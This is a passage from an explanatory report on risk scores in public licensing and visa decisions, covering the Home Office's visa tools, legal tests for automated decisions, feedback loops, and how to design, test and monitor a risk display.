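Bolt asked the Home Office to explain publicly how the tool worked and to set up checks covering all three colours. The Home Office accepted the recommendation but refused to release the method or the data, because applicants could use them to manipulate the system and because publishing the list of nationalities could damage relations with other countries. It did not describe any new checks in its reply.

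### The legal challenge and the new labels

Two campaigning organisations, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, took the Home Office to court over the tool. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) dates the challenge to early 2020, but *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, from the legal information service EIN, implies that it began in 2019. The organisations argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully by race, which in British equality law includes nationality, and that it contained feedback loops, in which its past ratings influenced its future ones.

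A feedback loop can arise even if officers are honest. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two countries and 5% of each group submit false documents. The tool rates most applicants from the first country red, so officers verify the documents of 80% of that group, compared with 20% of the second. Officers will find about 40 false applications in the first group and 10 in the second. If those findings go into the tool, the first country will look four times as risky, and its applicants will stay red.

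The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, so no court decided whether it was lawful or how far it had influenced officers.

Its replacement began with four questions. Had the applicant recently travelled to the UK, Ireland or certain other European countries, or lived in one of those other countries? Would the trip cost no more than 10% of their annual income? Had they or their sponsor been in work for the past two years? Would they stay for less than a month? Applications with at least three favourable answers were classed as "non-complex" and went to junior officers, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to more senior officers.

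In October 2021, the Home Office again told officers to examine some nationalities more closely, with a minister's authorisation. The following month it introduced a partly automated version, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). CARS uses the general questions and also compares applications with *risk profiles*, which are combinations of characteristics such as a nationality and a place of application. Neal's inspectors examined 42 profiles at the end of 2022. According to Tuckett, there were more than 200 for visit visas alone by June 2025.

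One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified it by saying that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. That rate may justify a closer look, but it would be a poor reason to refuse anyone.

The profiles draw mainly on asylum claims by people who had received visas and on refusals for false statements or documents. The refusal data still carries the risk of a feedback loop, because officers find more false documents where they check more often. Asylum claims are a better test because they don't depend on how closely an officer examined the application, although this data covers only people the Home Office admitted.

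### What visa officers see now

CARS mainly routes applications to officers. They no longer see a colour, but they can still find the classification in the case notes, and a junior officer knows that the applications in her queue started as non-complex.

Officers told Neal's inspectors that they paid little attention to CARS. One said, "[I] wouldn't waste my time looking to see why" it had sent a case a particular way. Some had practical reasons to distrust it. The staff who entered applications had daily targets of 50 or 70, and one told inspectors, "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words." Officers complained that this was causing a growing number of errors, though inspectors judged that CARS had correctly routed all but one of the 100 applications they sampled.

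In 81 of those 100 files, inspectors saw no evidence that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they had taken it into account, but they explained that this was a standard sentence and meant only that they had considered whether the case was complex. The Home Office said that it needed the note to show that an officer of the right grade had assessed the application. Neither number is strong evidence about influence, because an officer can be swayed by a label without mentioning it and may mention it only because the sentence is part of a template.

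One manager praised CARS by comparing it with the old system, under which "red was refuse and green was issue". In 2017, however, the Home Office had denied that the colour determined decisions. The manager's description was too strong for red, since officers granted about half of those applications, but it fits the figures for green much better.

Other managers wanted officers to know why an application had been flagged, because an officer who is unaware of a known risk may make a worse decision. This is the best argument for showing officers a rating, but it supports showing them specific facts more than showing them the word "complex". For example, an officer who reads that "several recent applicants with this employer submitted forged bank statements" knows what to check.

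The targets still encourage officers to accept the label. Junior officers had to decide 40 to 50 applications a day, or one every 9 to 11 minutes, and senior officers 25, the same as the target for red applications in 2017. An application that a junior officer passed to a senior colleague as complex didn't count towards the junior officer's total. Even so, junior officers passed on 529 (15%) of the roughly 3,620 applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022 that CARS had marked non-complex, so they were evidently willing to question the label.

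The review rules have improved more. Managers or colleagues are supposed to review 10% of decisions on both complex and non-complex applications, so agreeing with the label no longer exempts a decision from review. In practice, the number of reviews depended on how many experienced staff were free to do them.

Neal also found that staff had created their own risk rules. One centre required officers to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, although Home Office policy did not require this. Staff at one centre noticed that colleagues kept reclassifying non-complex applications from certain places, so they began to ignore the CARS result for all applications from those places. Another centre kept an electronic notebook that inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles. If an official rating is removed, officers may use cruder rules that nobody has tested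 for accuracy or discrimination, rather than judge each case afresh.

The order of checks also affects decisions. For one nationality, a manager had decided that officers should look at an application before anyone made the check that the risk profile called for. An officer could then refuse the visa without the check, but if she meant to grant it, the check went ahead. The check could therefore turn a grant into a refusal, but it could not prevent the refusal of an applicant whose documents were genuine but looked suspicious.

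Applicants classed as complex often wait longer for a decision, even if they get their visas. In Neal's figures for 1 November 2022, officers decided 92% of non-complex applications within the standard 15 working days, compared with 50% of complex ones. Between January 2024 and June 2025, CARS marked 21.2% of 4.2 million visit applications as complex. The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool. Tuckett accepts that CARS helps the Home Office use staff efficiently, but points out that it affects how much scrutiny an application receives.

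Of 29,402 student applications that CARS marked as complex, 43% had no additional checks or interviews. Officers granted 69% of the whole group and refused 23%, so a "complex" rating did not mean automatic refusal, just as a red rating had not. Officers said they found it hard to balance the number of decisions with their quality, and meeting some targets meant deciding applications without checks that might have helped.

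### Other kinds of permission

Canada divides the work on visitor visa applications more clearly between software and officers. Its immigration department began using the system for online applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it in 2022 to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. According to the department's published impact assessment, the software identifies the most routine applications and automatically finds those applicants eligible. An officer then checks for other reasons to refuse them entry, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers assess the eligibility of all other applicants, and the software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

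This prevents the software from refusing an eligible applicant on its own, but the software can still find an ineligible one eligible. It may also influence officers indirectly, since an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the software did not classify the case as routine. Still, it is clear in the Canadian system which judgement no officer has made. At Croydon, an officer was formally responsible for every green application but had six minutes to assess it.

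A rating's influence also depends on how much the rules leave to the official's judgement. Unlike visitors, applicants for the UK's seasonal worker visa, which covers farm work such as fruit picking, don't have to prove that they are "genuine". Officers told Tuckett's inspectors that it was hard to refuse someone with a certificate from an approved sponsor. They interviewed only two of about 65,000 applicants in 18 months. A red label on such an application would have little effect, because an officer who distrusted the applicant would seldom have legal grounds to refuse.

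There is very little comparable evidence on business, transport or professional licences. DVSA shares its operator bands with the office that handles lorry and bus licences, but there seem to be no published figures on how licensing decisions vary with the band, and no experiment that showed officials the band for only some applicants. The same appears to be true of licences to sell alcohol, drive a taxi or practise a profession. Visa decisions are a reasonable guide to what might happen with these licences, except that a business that loses its licence usually has a lawyer, a right of appeal and a strong reason to challenge the score, while a tourist refused a visa often goes elsewhere.

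### Did the official decide?

A person who is refused a license or visa may want to argue that the score determined the decision and the official merely signed it. Courts and legislators have developed several tests for this, most of which depend on how much the official relied on the score.

The oldest British test, the rule against *fettering discretion*, predates computers in licensing. An authority that decides individual cases may adopt a policy, but must not apply it so rigidly that it stops considering exceptions. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, and the government refused it a grant because the cylinders cost about £20 each, below the policy's cut-off of £25 per item. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970, holding that an authority could have a precise rule so long as it remained willing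 to listen to anyone with something new to say.

By that standard, the Home Office could lawfully have told officers to treat red applications with suspicion, provided that it had the power to make the distinctions used to assign the colour. It could not have told them to refuse every red application regardless of the evidence. The Croydon figures would help the Home Office, because officers who grant half of all red applications are plainly listening to some applicants. An individual could still win by proving that the officer who refused their application had not listened to them.

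European data protection law gives people a general right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this right can apply to a score even if a person takes the final step. Many organisations had assumed that it didn't. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to give details. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision.

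The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision, because the duty to explain the score would then fall on the lender, which wouldn't know how, and not on the agency that understood it.

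Proving that someone "draws strongly" on a score presents the same difficulty as the Croydon table. A lender might refuse 98% of low scorers because it follows the score, or because it examines their finances and reaches the same conclusion. Better evidence than the refusal rate would be whether staff look at anything else, how long they take, and what happens when they disagree with the score.

The ruling does not bind British courts, and the UK has since written its own test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. If a significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement, the person affected must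 be able to learn about it, respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

An officer has probably been meaningfully involved in a decision if she reads the documents behind a red application and can grant it, even if the colour influenced her. Refusing a page of red applications with a single click probably does not count. The Act sets no minimum review time for meaningful involvement. Legal challenges are unlikely to expose over-trust in green ratings, because only refused applicants bring them.

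Canadian courts have focused less on the software. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that his refusal rested on artificial intelligence because the officer had used Chinook, a program that assembles applicants' details. The judge said that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to determine whether it was reasonable, whether or not artificial intelligence had played a part. This approach spares courts from having to reconstruct an officer's thinking. But an officer who follows a wrong score can often write reasons that sound sensible, so a judge who looks only at the reasons may miss the score's influence.

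Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which it names, and can disregard or override the output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities examine visa applications, but does not mention licences for food businesses or lorry operators. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply to the listed uses, including visas, from 2 December 2027.

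Article 14 concerns what officials are able to do. A system could meet it with an override button and a training module, even if the agency's target leaves officials only six minutes for each case. The agency has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court could perhaps treat time as part of that support.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin required written warnings with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. A man who had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting objected that the judge had considered his COMPAS scores. At sentencing, the judge had told him that the tool identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The Supreme Court upheld his six-year prison sentence but ruled that judges must not use the scores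 to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

It also required any report containing the scores to include warnings to the judge that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual, that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

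All of this is useful, but it leaves a judge unsure what to do with the score. A judge warned that a tool may overrate some people still doesn't know by how much, or whether this defendant is one of them. The same text appears on every report, whether the score is right or wrong, so judges have little reason to keep reading it. They would have something to weigh if the report stated how many of every 100 people with this score went on to reoffend.

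The requirement to give independent reasons is stronger, because it makes the judge look at the rest of the file, but it can't show what the score contributed. The judge in *Loomis* said afterwards that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may well have been right, but he had seen the scores before he reached those findings.

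## Designing a risk display and testing it before and after launch

An agency that plans to introduce risk scores must first decide whether the official judging a case should see the score. If so, it must choose what appears on the screen, when it appears and what the official has to do to disagree with it. The evidence so far favours some answers over others, but not firmly enough for an agency to skip testing its own display.

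### Whether the official sees the score

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) hides its software's analysis from officers handling visitor visa applications from abroad, but shows officers some of the results for work permits requested inside Canada. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to IRCC's impact assessment, visitor visa officers don't know the rules that sort applications and receive nothing about the system's analysis. For the work permits, officers get a spreadsheet that shows the group the software assigned to each application, beside key facts from the file. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes this presentation as neutral. IRCC trains officers not to let the result influence them, and its manual says that the groups give no guidance on an applicant's risk.

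The neutral display is hard to defend. If officers follow the instruction, the result doesn't help them decide the case. The instruction is also not quite accurate, because the sorting criteria include known concerns about whether someone may enter Canada. An officer who knows that has some reason to read the group as a warning. If an agency doesn't want a result to influence a decision, leaving it off the screen is simpler.

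Hiding a score has a drawback when the score summarises records that the official has no time to read. In the Colorado trial, children seem to have fared better when staff could see the score. The case for hiding it is stronger when the official will soon have better evidence of her own, as a kitchen inspector will, or when the score partly predicts what her colleagues would decide, as the Home Office's red rating did.

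An agency could reasonably start by showing the score to whoever plans the visits, since they need it to decide which premises to visit first. The person who inspects the premises needs only the facts behind the score, such as the breaches found at the last visit. In a small office, the same person does both jobs, so the agency can hide the score for only a sample of visits. A licensing officer should also get the facts, but not the risk level or numerical score unless a test shows that adding either improves decisions.

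Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector, recommend giving each part of a task to the official or the software, whichever does it better. Where the software is clearly better, they would bar officials from changing its output. That makes sense for checking whether a company has paid its fees, but the Colorado evidence suggests it would be a mistake for predicting harm to a child, because choosing families by score alone did no better than letting staff who could see the score choose.

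A risk score needs testing even when it is hidden, because using it to assign applications can affect how closely an officer examines them, as happened in British visa work. But according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a tool that neither recommends nor makes a decision about an applicant doesn't need an impact assessment, and several tools that only assign applications to officers have none.

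### What goes on the screen

Each risk level should name an action. "Visit this month" is clearer than "high risk", because the official doesn't have to work out what "high" means or what to do about it. For a licence, the action should be a check, such as "confirm when the lease began", rather than "refuse".

The display should show the number beside the risk level as both a percentage and a count, since several formats together seem to work better than one. It should also show the base rate next to the number.

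Officials also need to know how often the score has been right. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Only about 18% of those it rates high-risk reoffend, but the screen doesn't show that figure. Zerilli and colleagues cite early evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about a tool's low accuracy can offset some automation bias. A well-calibrated score displayed as "34 in every 100" already includes this warning, because about 66 of every 100 cases with that score won't have the predicted outcome.

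The reasons shown for a score should be facts that the official can check, each with a date and a link to the record, and should include any that lower the risk. The screen should also show the date of the newest data, because a score calculated in October from records that end in August would leave out a clean inspection in September.

Finally, the screen should list what the score leaves out, such as customers' complaints, because the official's own knowledge is most useful there.

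### Colour

Under the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for accessible websites, a page must not rely on colour alone to inform users, signal an action, ask for a response or set one element apart from another (*Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)*). Level A is the most basic of the standard's three levels.

Colours that also differ in lightness can sometimes meet the rule without a further cue, if the contrast between them is at least 3:1. But W3C says that a design needs another visible cue, whatever the contrast, when the user has to recognise a particular colour, as with a green outline for "valid" and a red one for "invalid". A red, amber and green risk display relies on recognising colours in this way, so it needs a word or a shape as well.

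The cue must be visible on the screen. Other rules also require hidden text for screen readers, but that doesn't help someone who can see the screen and can't tell red from green. A quick test, from *1.4.1 Use of Colour (A)* in the British government's WCAG Primer, is to check that the information is just as easy to understand in greyscale.

### When the score appears

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether judging first reduces anchoring. In the first, 150 adults in Spain judged whether the defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. Half first saw an AI system's assessment, on a screen modelled on RisCanvi, and had to confirm or change it. The rest gave their own judgement first. The assessment matched the witnesses' testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the last. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people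 saw them before judging.

That research focused on wrong advice, but an agency also needs to know how judging a case before seeing the advice affects decisions when the advice is right. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested both good and misleading advice with trainee teachers in China. In the two groups that received AI advice, each participant handled 12 classroom problems, six with good recommendations and six with misleading ones. One of these groups judged each problem before seeing the recommendation. When the advice was misleading, that group had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer. When the advice was good, its odds were 0.82 times the other group's, a difference that could be due to chance.

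Suppose that officials who see the score first decide correctly in 40% of cases when it is wrong and 80% when it is right. Based on Yan's odds, having them judge each case before seeing the score would raise the 40% to about 56% and lower the 80% to about 77%. This would improve decisions overall if the score were wrong in more than about one case in six. The margin of error is wide. At one end, judging first does not reduce accuracy when the score is right, and at the other, it improves decisions overall only if the score is wrong in more than a third of cases.

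This is more encouraging than the experiment with veterinary radiologists, who became less likely to follow the tool whether it was right or wrong. But trainee teachers and Spanish volunteers may not respond as licensing officers would, so the order is worth testing with the agency's own staff. Judging before seeing the score is most promising where decisions are hard to reverse and the score is often wrong. It makes little sense for a ranked list of visits, because the score is meant to help choose which cases to look at.

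### What an override requires

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, examined the tool using documents it obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this pushes officials towards accepting. In August 2025 it complained to the UK's data protection regulator about IPIC and a second tool, according to its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

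The documents don't establish how often officials accept a wrong recommendation, but the incentive to accept recommendations is clear and easy to remove. Agreeing and overriding should take the same number of steps, and officials should have equally long to correct either decision. If an official records her main reason before she sees the score, she can use that reason whether she agrees or overrides.

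The record of an override can be short. In GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, argues for "documented exceptions": an inspector may depart from a rule that doesn't fit the situation if she records her decision and what she did instead. He was writing about inspection rules, but the idea also suits risk scores. It would help if she also recorded whether the score's data already included the fact she relied on. If half of all overrides cite customers' complaints that the score doesn't use, the agency knows to add them to the model.

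### A finished display

An inspector planning her month might open the screen for Harbour Grill, the invented restaurant from the first section, and see "Visit this month" at the top in large black letters on white, beside a dark red octagon. A business rated amber would have a triangle and "Visit if time allows", and one rated green would have a circle and "No visit needed yet".

The text below that is in ordinary type and reads, "Of every 100 businesses like this one, about 34 have a serious breach (34%). The other 66 do not. The town's average is 12 in 100."

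The display then gives the reasons: "Raises the risk: two breaches on 12 March; new manager since June. Lowers the risk: staff finished food safety training in May." Clicking on a reason opens the record. Another line reads: "Uses records up to 15 September. Leaves out customers' complaints and anything you have seen or heard yourself."

The display has two buttons of the same size at the bottom, "Visit this month" and "Do something else". Both open the same short list of reasons, where the inspector can add one line of her own.

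A licensing officer would first see the dated facts and the list of omissions, without the octagon or the percentage. She would then record a provisional decision and her reason. She would see the score only after that, and only if the agency's test supported showing it to her.

### Testing the display before launch

In the test, officials decide closed cases again with the names removed. For each file, the software randomly assigns each official to see it marked red, marked green, or with no risk level. The rest of the file is the same for everyone, and no official sees a file twice.

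The agency needs some test files in which the documents settle the decision, as the café owner's lease did. Because a good score ought to change some decisions, it also needs files in which the documents leave real doubt and an accurate score should determine the outcome.

| Kind of file | Over-trust | Disregard | Good use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers settle the case | Red raises refusals | No change | No change |
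| Papers leave real doubt | Red raises refusals | No change | Red raises refusals |

Yan's experiment is a useful model because, for each problem, some participants saw a good recommendation and others saw a misleading one. An unusually hard problem therefore couldn't make one kind of advice look worse.

**How many judgements are enough?** To detect a rise in refusals from 30% with no level to 40% with a red one, the number needed in each group is

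*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² / (0.40 − 0.30)²,

which comes to about 356. The 0.35 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Three groups need 1,068 judgements. If the agency compares both red and green with no level and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, it needs about 432 in each group. Detecting a rise of only five points, from 30% to 35%, takes about 1,377.

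These figures assume that each judgement comes from a different official, and few agencies have that many. If each official judges several files, the answers are less informative, because a strict official tends to be strict on all of them. The number of judgements then has to rise by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of files per official and *r* is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With ten files each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 677 judgements, or 68 officials.

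An agency can avoid most of this increase by giving every official some files of each kind. Strict officials then raise the refusal rate equally for red, green and unmarked files, so the comparison isn't affected. With 12 files each, four for each display, 89 officials would supply 356 judgements per display. The test would need more officials if they differed widely in how they respond to the colours. Some officials may also guess its purpose when they see that certain files show no risk level.

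Officials should work at their normal pace during tests. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI predictions, found that time pressure increased the weight they gave the predictions in their final judgements. Even without time pressure, they gave the predictions more weight than the study's rational benchmark of 50%. A test with no time limit could therefore make a display look safer than it will be in an office with a backlog. An afternoon's test also cannot show whether officials will stop checking the scores after months of correct ones.

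### Monitoring after launch

Once the display is in use, the agency should hide the score in a random sample of cases, perhaps 5%, but still record it. These blind cases are the most valuable part of the monitoring because the other measures are hard to interpret without them.

| Measure | Sign of over-trust | Sign of disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Blind sample | Officials make more mistakes when they see a wrong score than when they see none | Decisions are the same with and without the score, even when it is right and they are wrong |
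| Hit rate by level | Inspectors find more at red premises, and less at green ones, when they can see the colour | Hit rate is close to the base rate, although blind visits find far more at red premises |
| Accuracy of overrides | Few overrides, nearly all correct, while many wrong scores go unchallenged | Many overrides, mostly wrong |
| Time per case | Officials agree within seconds, without opening the file | Officials never open the score's reasons, and take as long as on blind cases |
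| Agreement by official | Close to 100%, and far above the same official's rate on blind cases | The same as on blind cases |

Each sign is a reason to look further. If officials decide green cases in three minutes instead of twelve and make no more mistakes than on blind cases, the score has saved time. A score may also improve decisions without changing how many go each way, as in Colorado, so the agency has to compare the quality of blind and ordinary decisions.

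Nobody can observe how a refused licence applicant would have behaved, so a panel of experienced officials could judge a sample of files without seeing the score or the original decision. The panel will also make mistakes, but the score can't cause them.

The accuracy of overrides is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose the score is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases.

| Officials' behaviour | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong scores followed | Total mistakes |
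|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 20 | 18 (90%) | 82 | 84 |
| Good use | 110 | 75 (68%) | 25 | 60 |
| Disregard | 300 | 70 (23%) | 30 | 260 |

The officials who trust the score too much have the most accurate overrides, because they override only obvious errors. A manager who reviewed only overrides would rate these officials best, even though they make 40% more mistakes than those who use the score well. To find the 82 wrong scores they followed, the manager also has to check a sample of cases where they agreed with the score.

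High agreement is equally ambiguous. Officials who use RisCanvi depart from its rating only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. They may trust it too much, or they might have reached most of the same ratings without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first judgement already matched the advice. Suppose an official's first judgement matches the score in 800 of 1,000 cases, and she changes her judgement to match it in 170 of the other 200. She agrees with the score 97% of the time, but the rate at which she gave way when they disagreed, 85%, is more revealing. Recording first judgements makes it possible to calculate this rate, and to count separately how often she gave up a correct answer and how often she kept a wrong one.

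Comparing officials also requires assigning cases at random, because otherwise the staff who get the hardest files will seem the most resistant to the score. Even with random assignment, an official whose true agreement rate is 85% could easily show anything from 80% to 90% over 200 cases by chance. If managers treat low agreement as misconduct, officials will agree with the score more often, regardless of its quality.

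IRCC already has part of such a system. According to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), it gives full human review to a percentage of the visitor visa applications that its software would find eligible. This check covers favourable results, which no applicant would challenge. For work permits, the department monitors whether officers reach the same favourable results as its tools. Either check is independent only if the officer doesn't know what the software concluded. Otherwise, agreement could mean that the software is accurate or that the officer deferred to it.

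### The feedback loop

Monitoring also has to cover the data the agency uses to retrain its model. Suppose a town has 1,000 red premises and 1,000 green ones, and the colours are wrong because 10% of each group are in breach every year, with new breaches replacing those that owners fix. Inspectors can make 500 visits and find every breach at the premises they visit. The model learns from recorded breaches and treats unvisited premises as clean. Each year, the agency moves 50 visits to the group with the higher score.

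| Year | Visits to red | Visits to green | Breaches recorded, red | Breaches recorded, green | Red's apparent risk compared with green's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 350 | 150 | 35 | 15 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 4 times |

As with the visa checks, examining one group more closely makes it seem riskier. By the third year, red premises appear four times as risky as green ones, although the real risk is the same. The hit rate is a clue to this, since inspectors find a breach on 10% of visits to either group.

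*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves with a mathematical model that software which learns from the crimes police discover can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. Reports from the public weaken this feedback loop but don't remove it, so a food agency shouldn't expect customers' complaints to solve the problem. *Beyond Ads* (2021) warns that algorithms could similarly keep sending inspectors to the same facilities.

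Training the model on breaches per visit instead of breaches per premises corrects the problem in this example because the visits within each colour are typical of the group. In practice, inspectors may visit green premises only after a complaint. If 25 of 100 such visits found a breach, green premises would look much worse than they are. If green premises get no visits, their rate of breaches per visit can't be calculated.

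Random visits provide the missing data. If the agency sets aside 100 of its 500 visits for premises picked at random from the whole list, about 50 will fall in each group. Inspectors will find about five breaches in each, so the groups will look equally risky however the agency uses its other 400 visits. One year's sample is too small to rely on, since each group's true breach rate could plausibly be from 2% to 18%. After four years, with 200 random visits to each group, the range narrows to about 6% to 14%.

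The agency can also use its other visits if it knows how likely each premises was to get one. In the third year, inspectors visited 400 of the 1,000 red premises and 100 of the 1,000 green ones, so each red visit stands for 2.5 premises and each green visit for ten. If inspectors picked premises at random within each colour, the 40 breaches they found at red premises and the 10 at green premises each represent 100, and both totals are correct. This method fails for any premises with no chance of a visit, but random visits give every premises some chance.

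Inspectors shouldn't know a premises' risk colour when they make random visits. If they search harder at red premises and find 90% of the breaches there but only 60% at green ones, red premises will appear 1.5 times as risky even if both have the same breach rate.

Making some visits random only modestly reduces the number of breaches found. In the earlier example of 10,000 premises, 1,000 visits to red premises found 350 breaches. Moving 100 of those visits to random premises would miss about 35 of those breaches and find about 10 others, reducing the total by 7%. Verspeek (2026), in *The potential and risks of data-driven risk-based inspection for regulatory oversight*, simulated inspections by the Dutch nuclear regulator and found that partly random visits broadened coverage but had only a limited direct effect on missed high-risk cases. Better data had the most potential to reduce missed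 cases. An agency that judges random visits only by the breaches they find is therefore likely to cut them and lose the data that could correct its scores.
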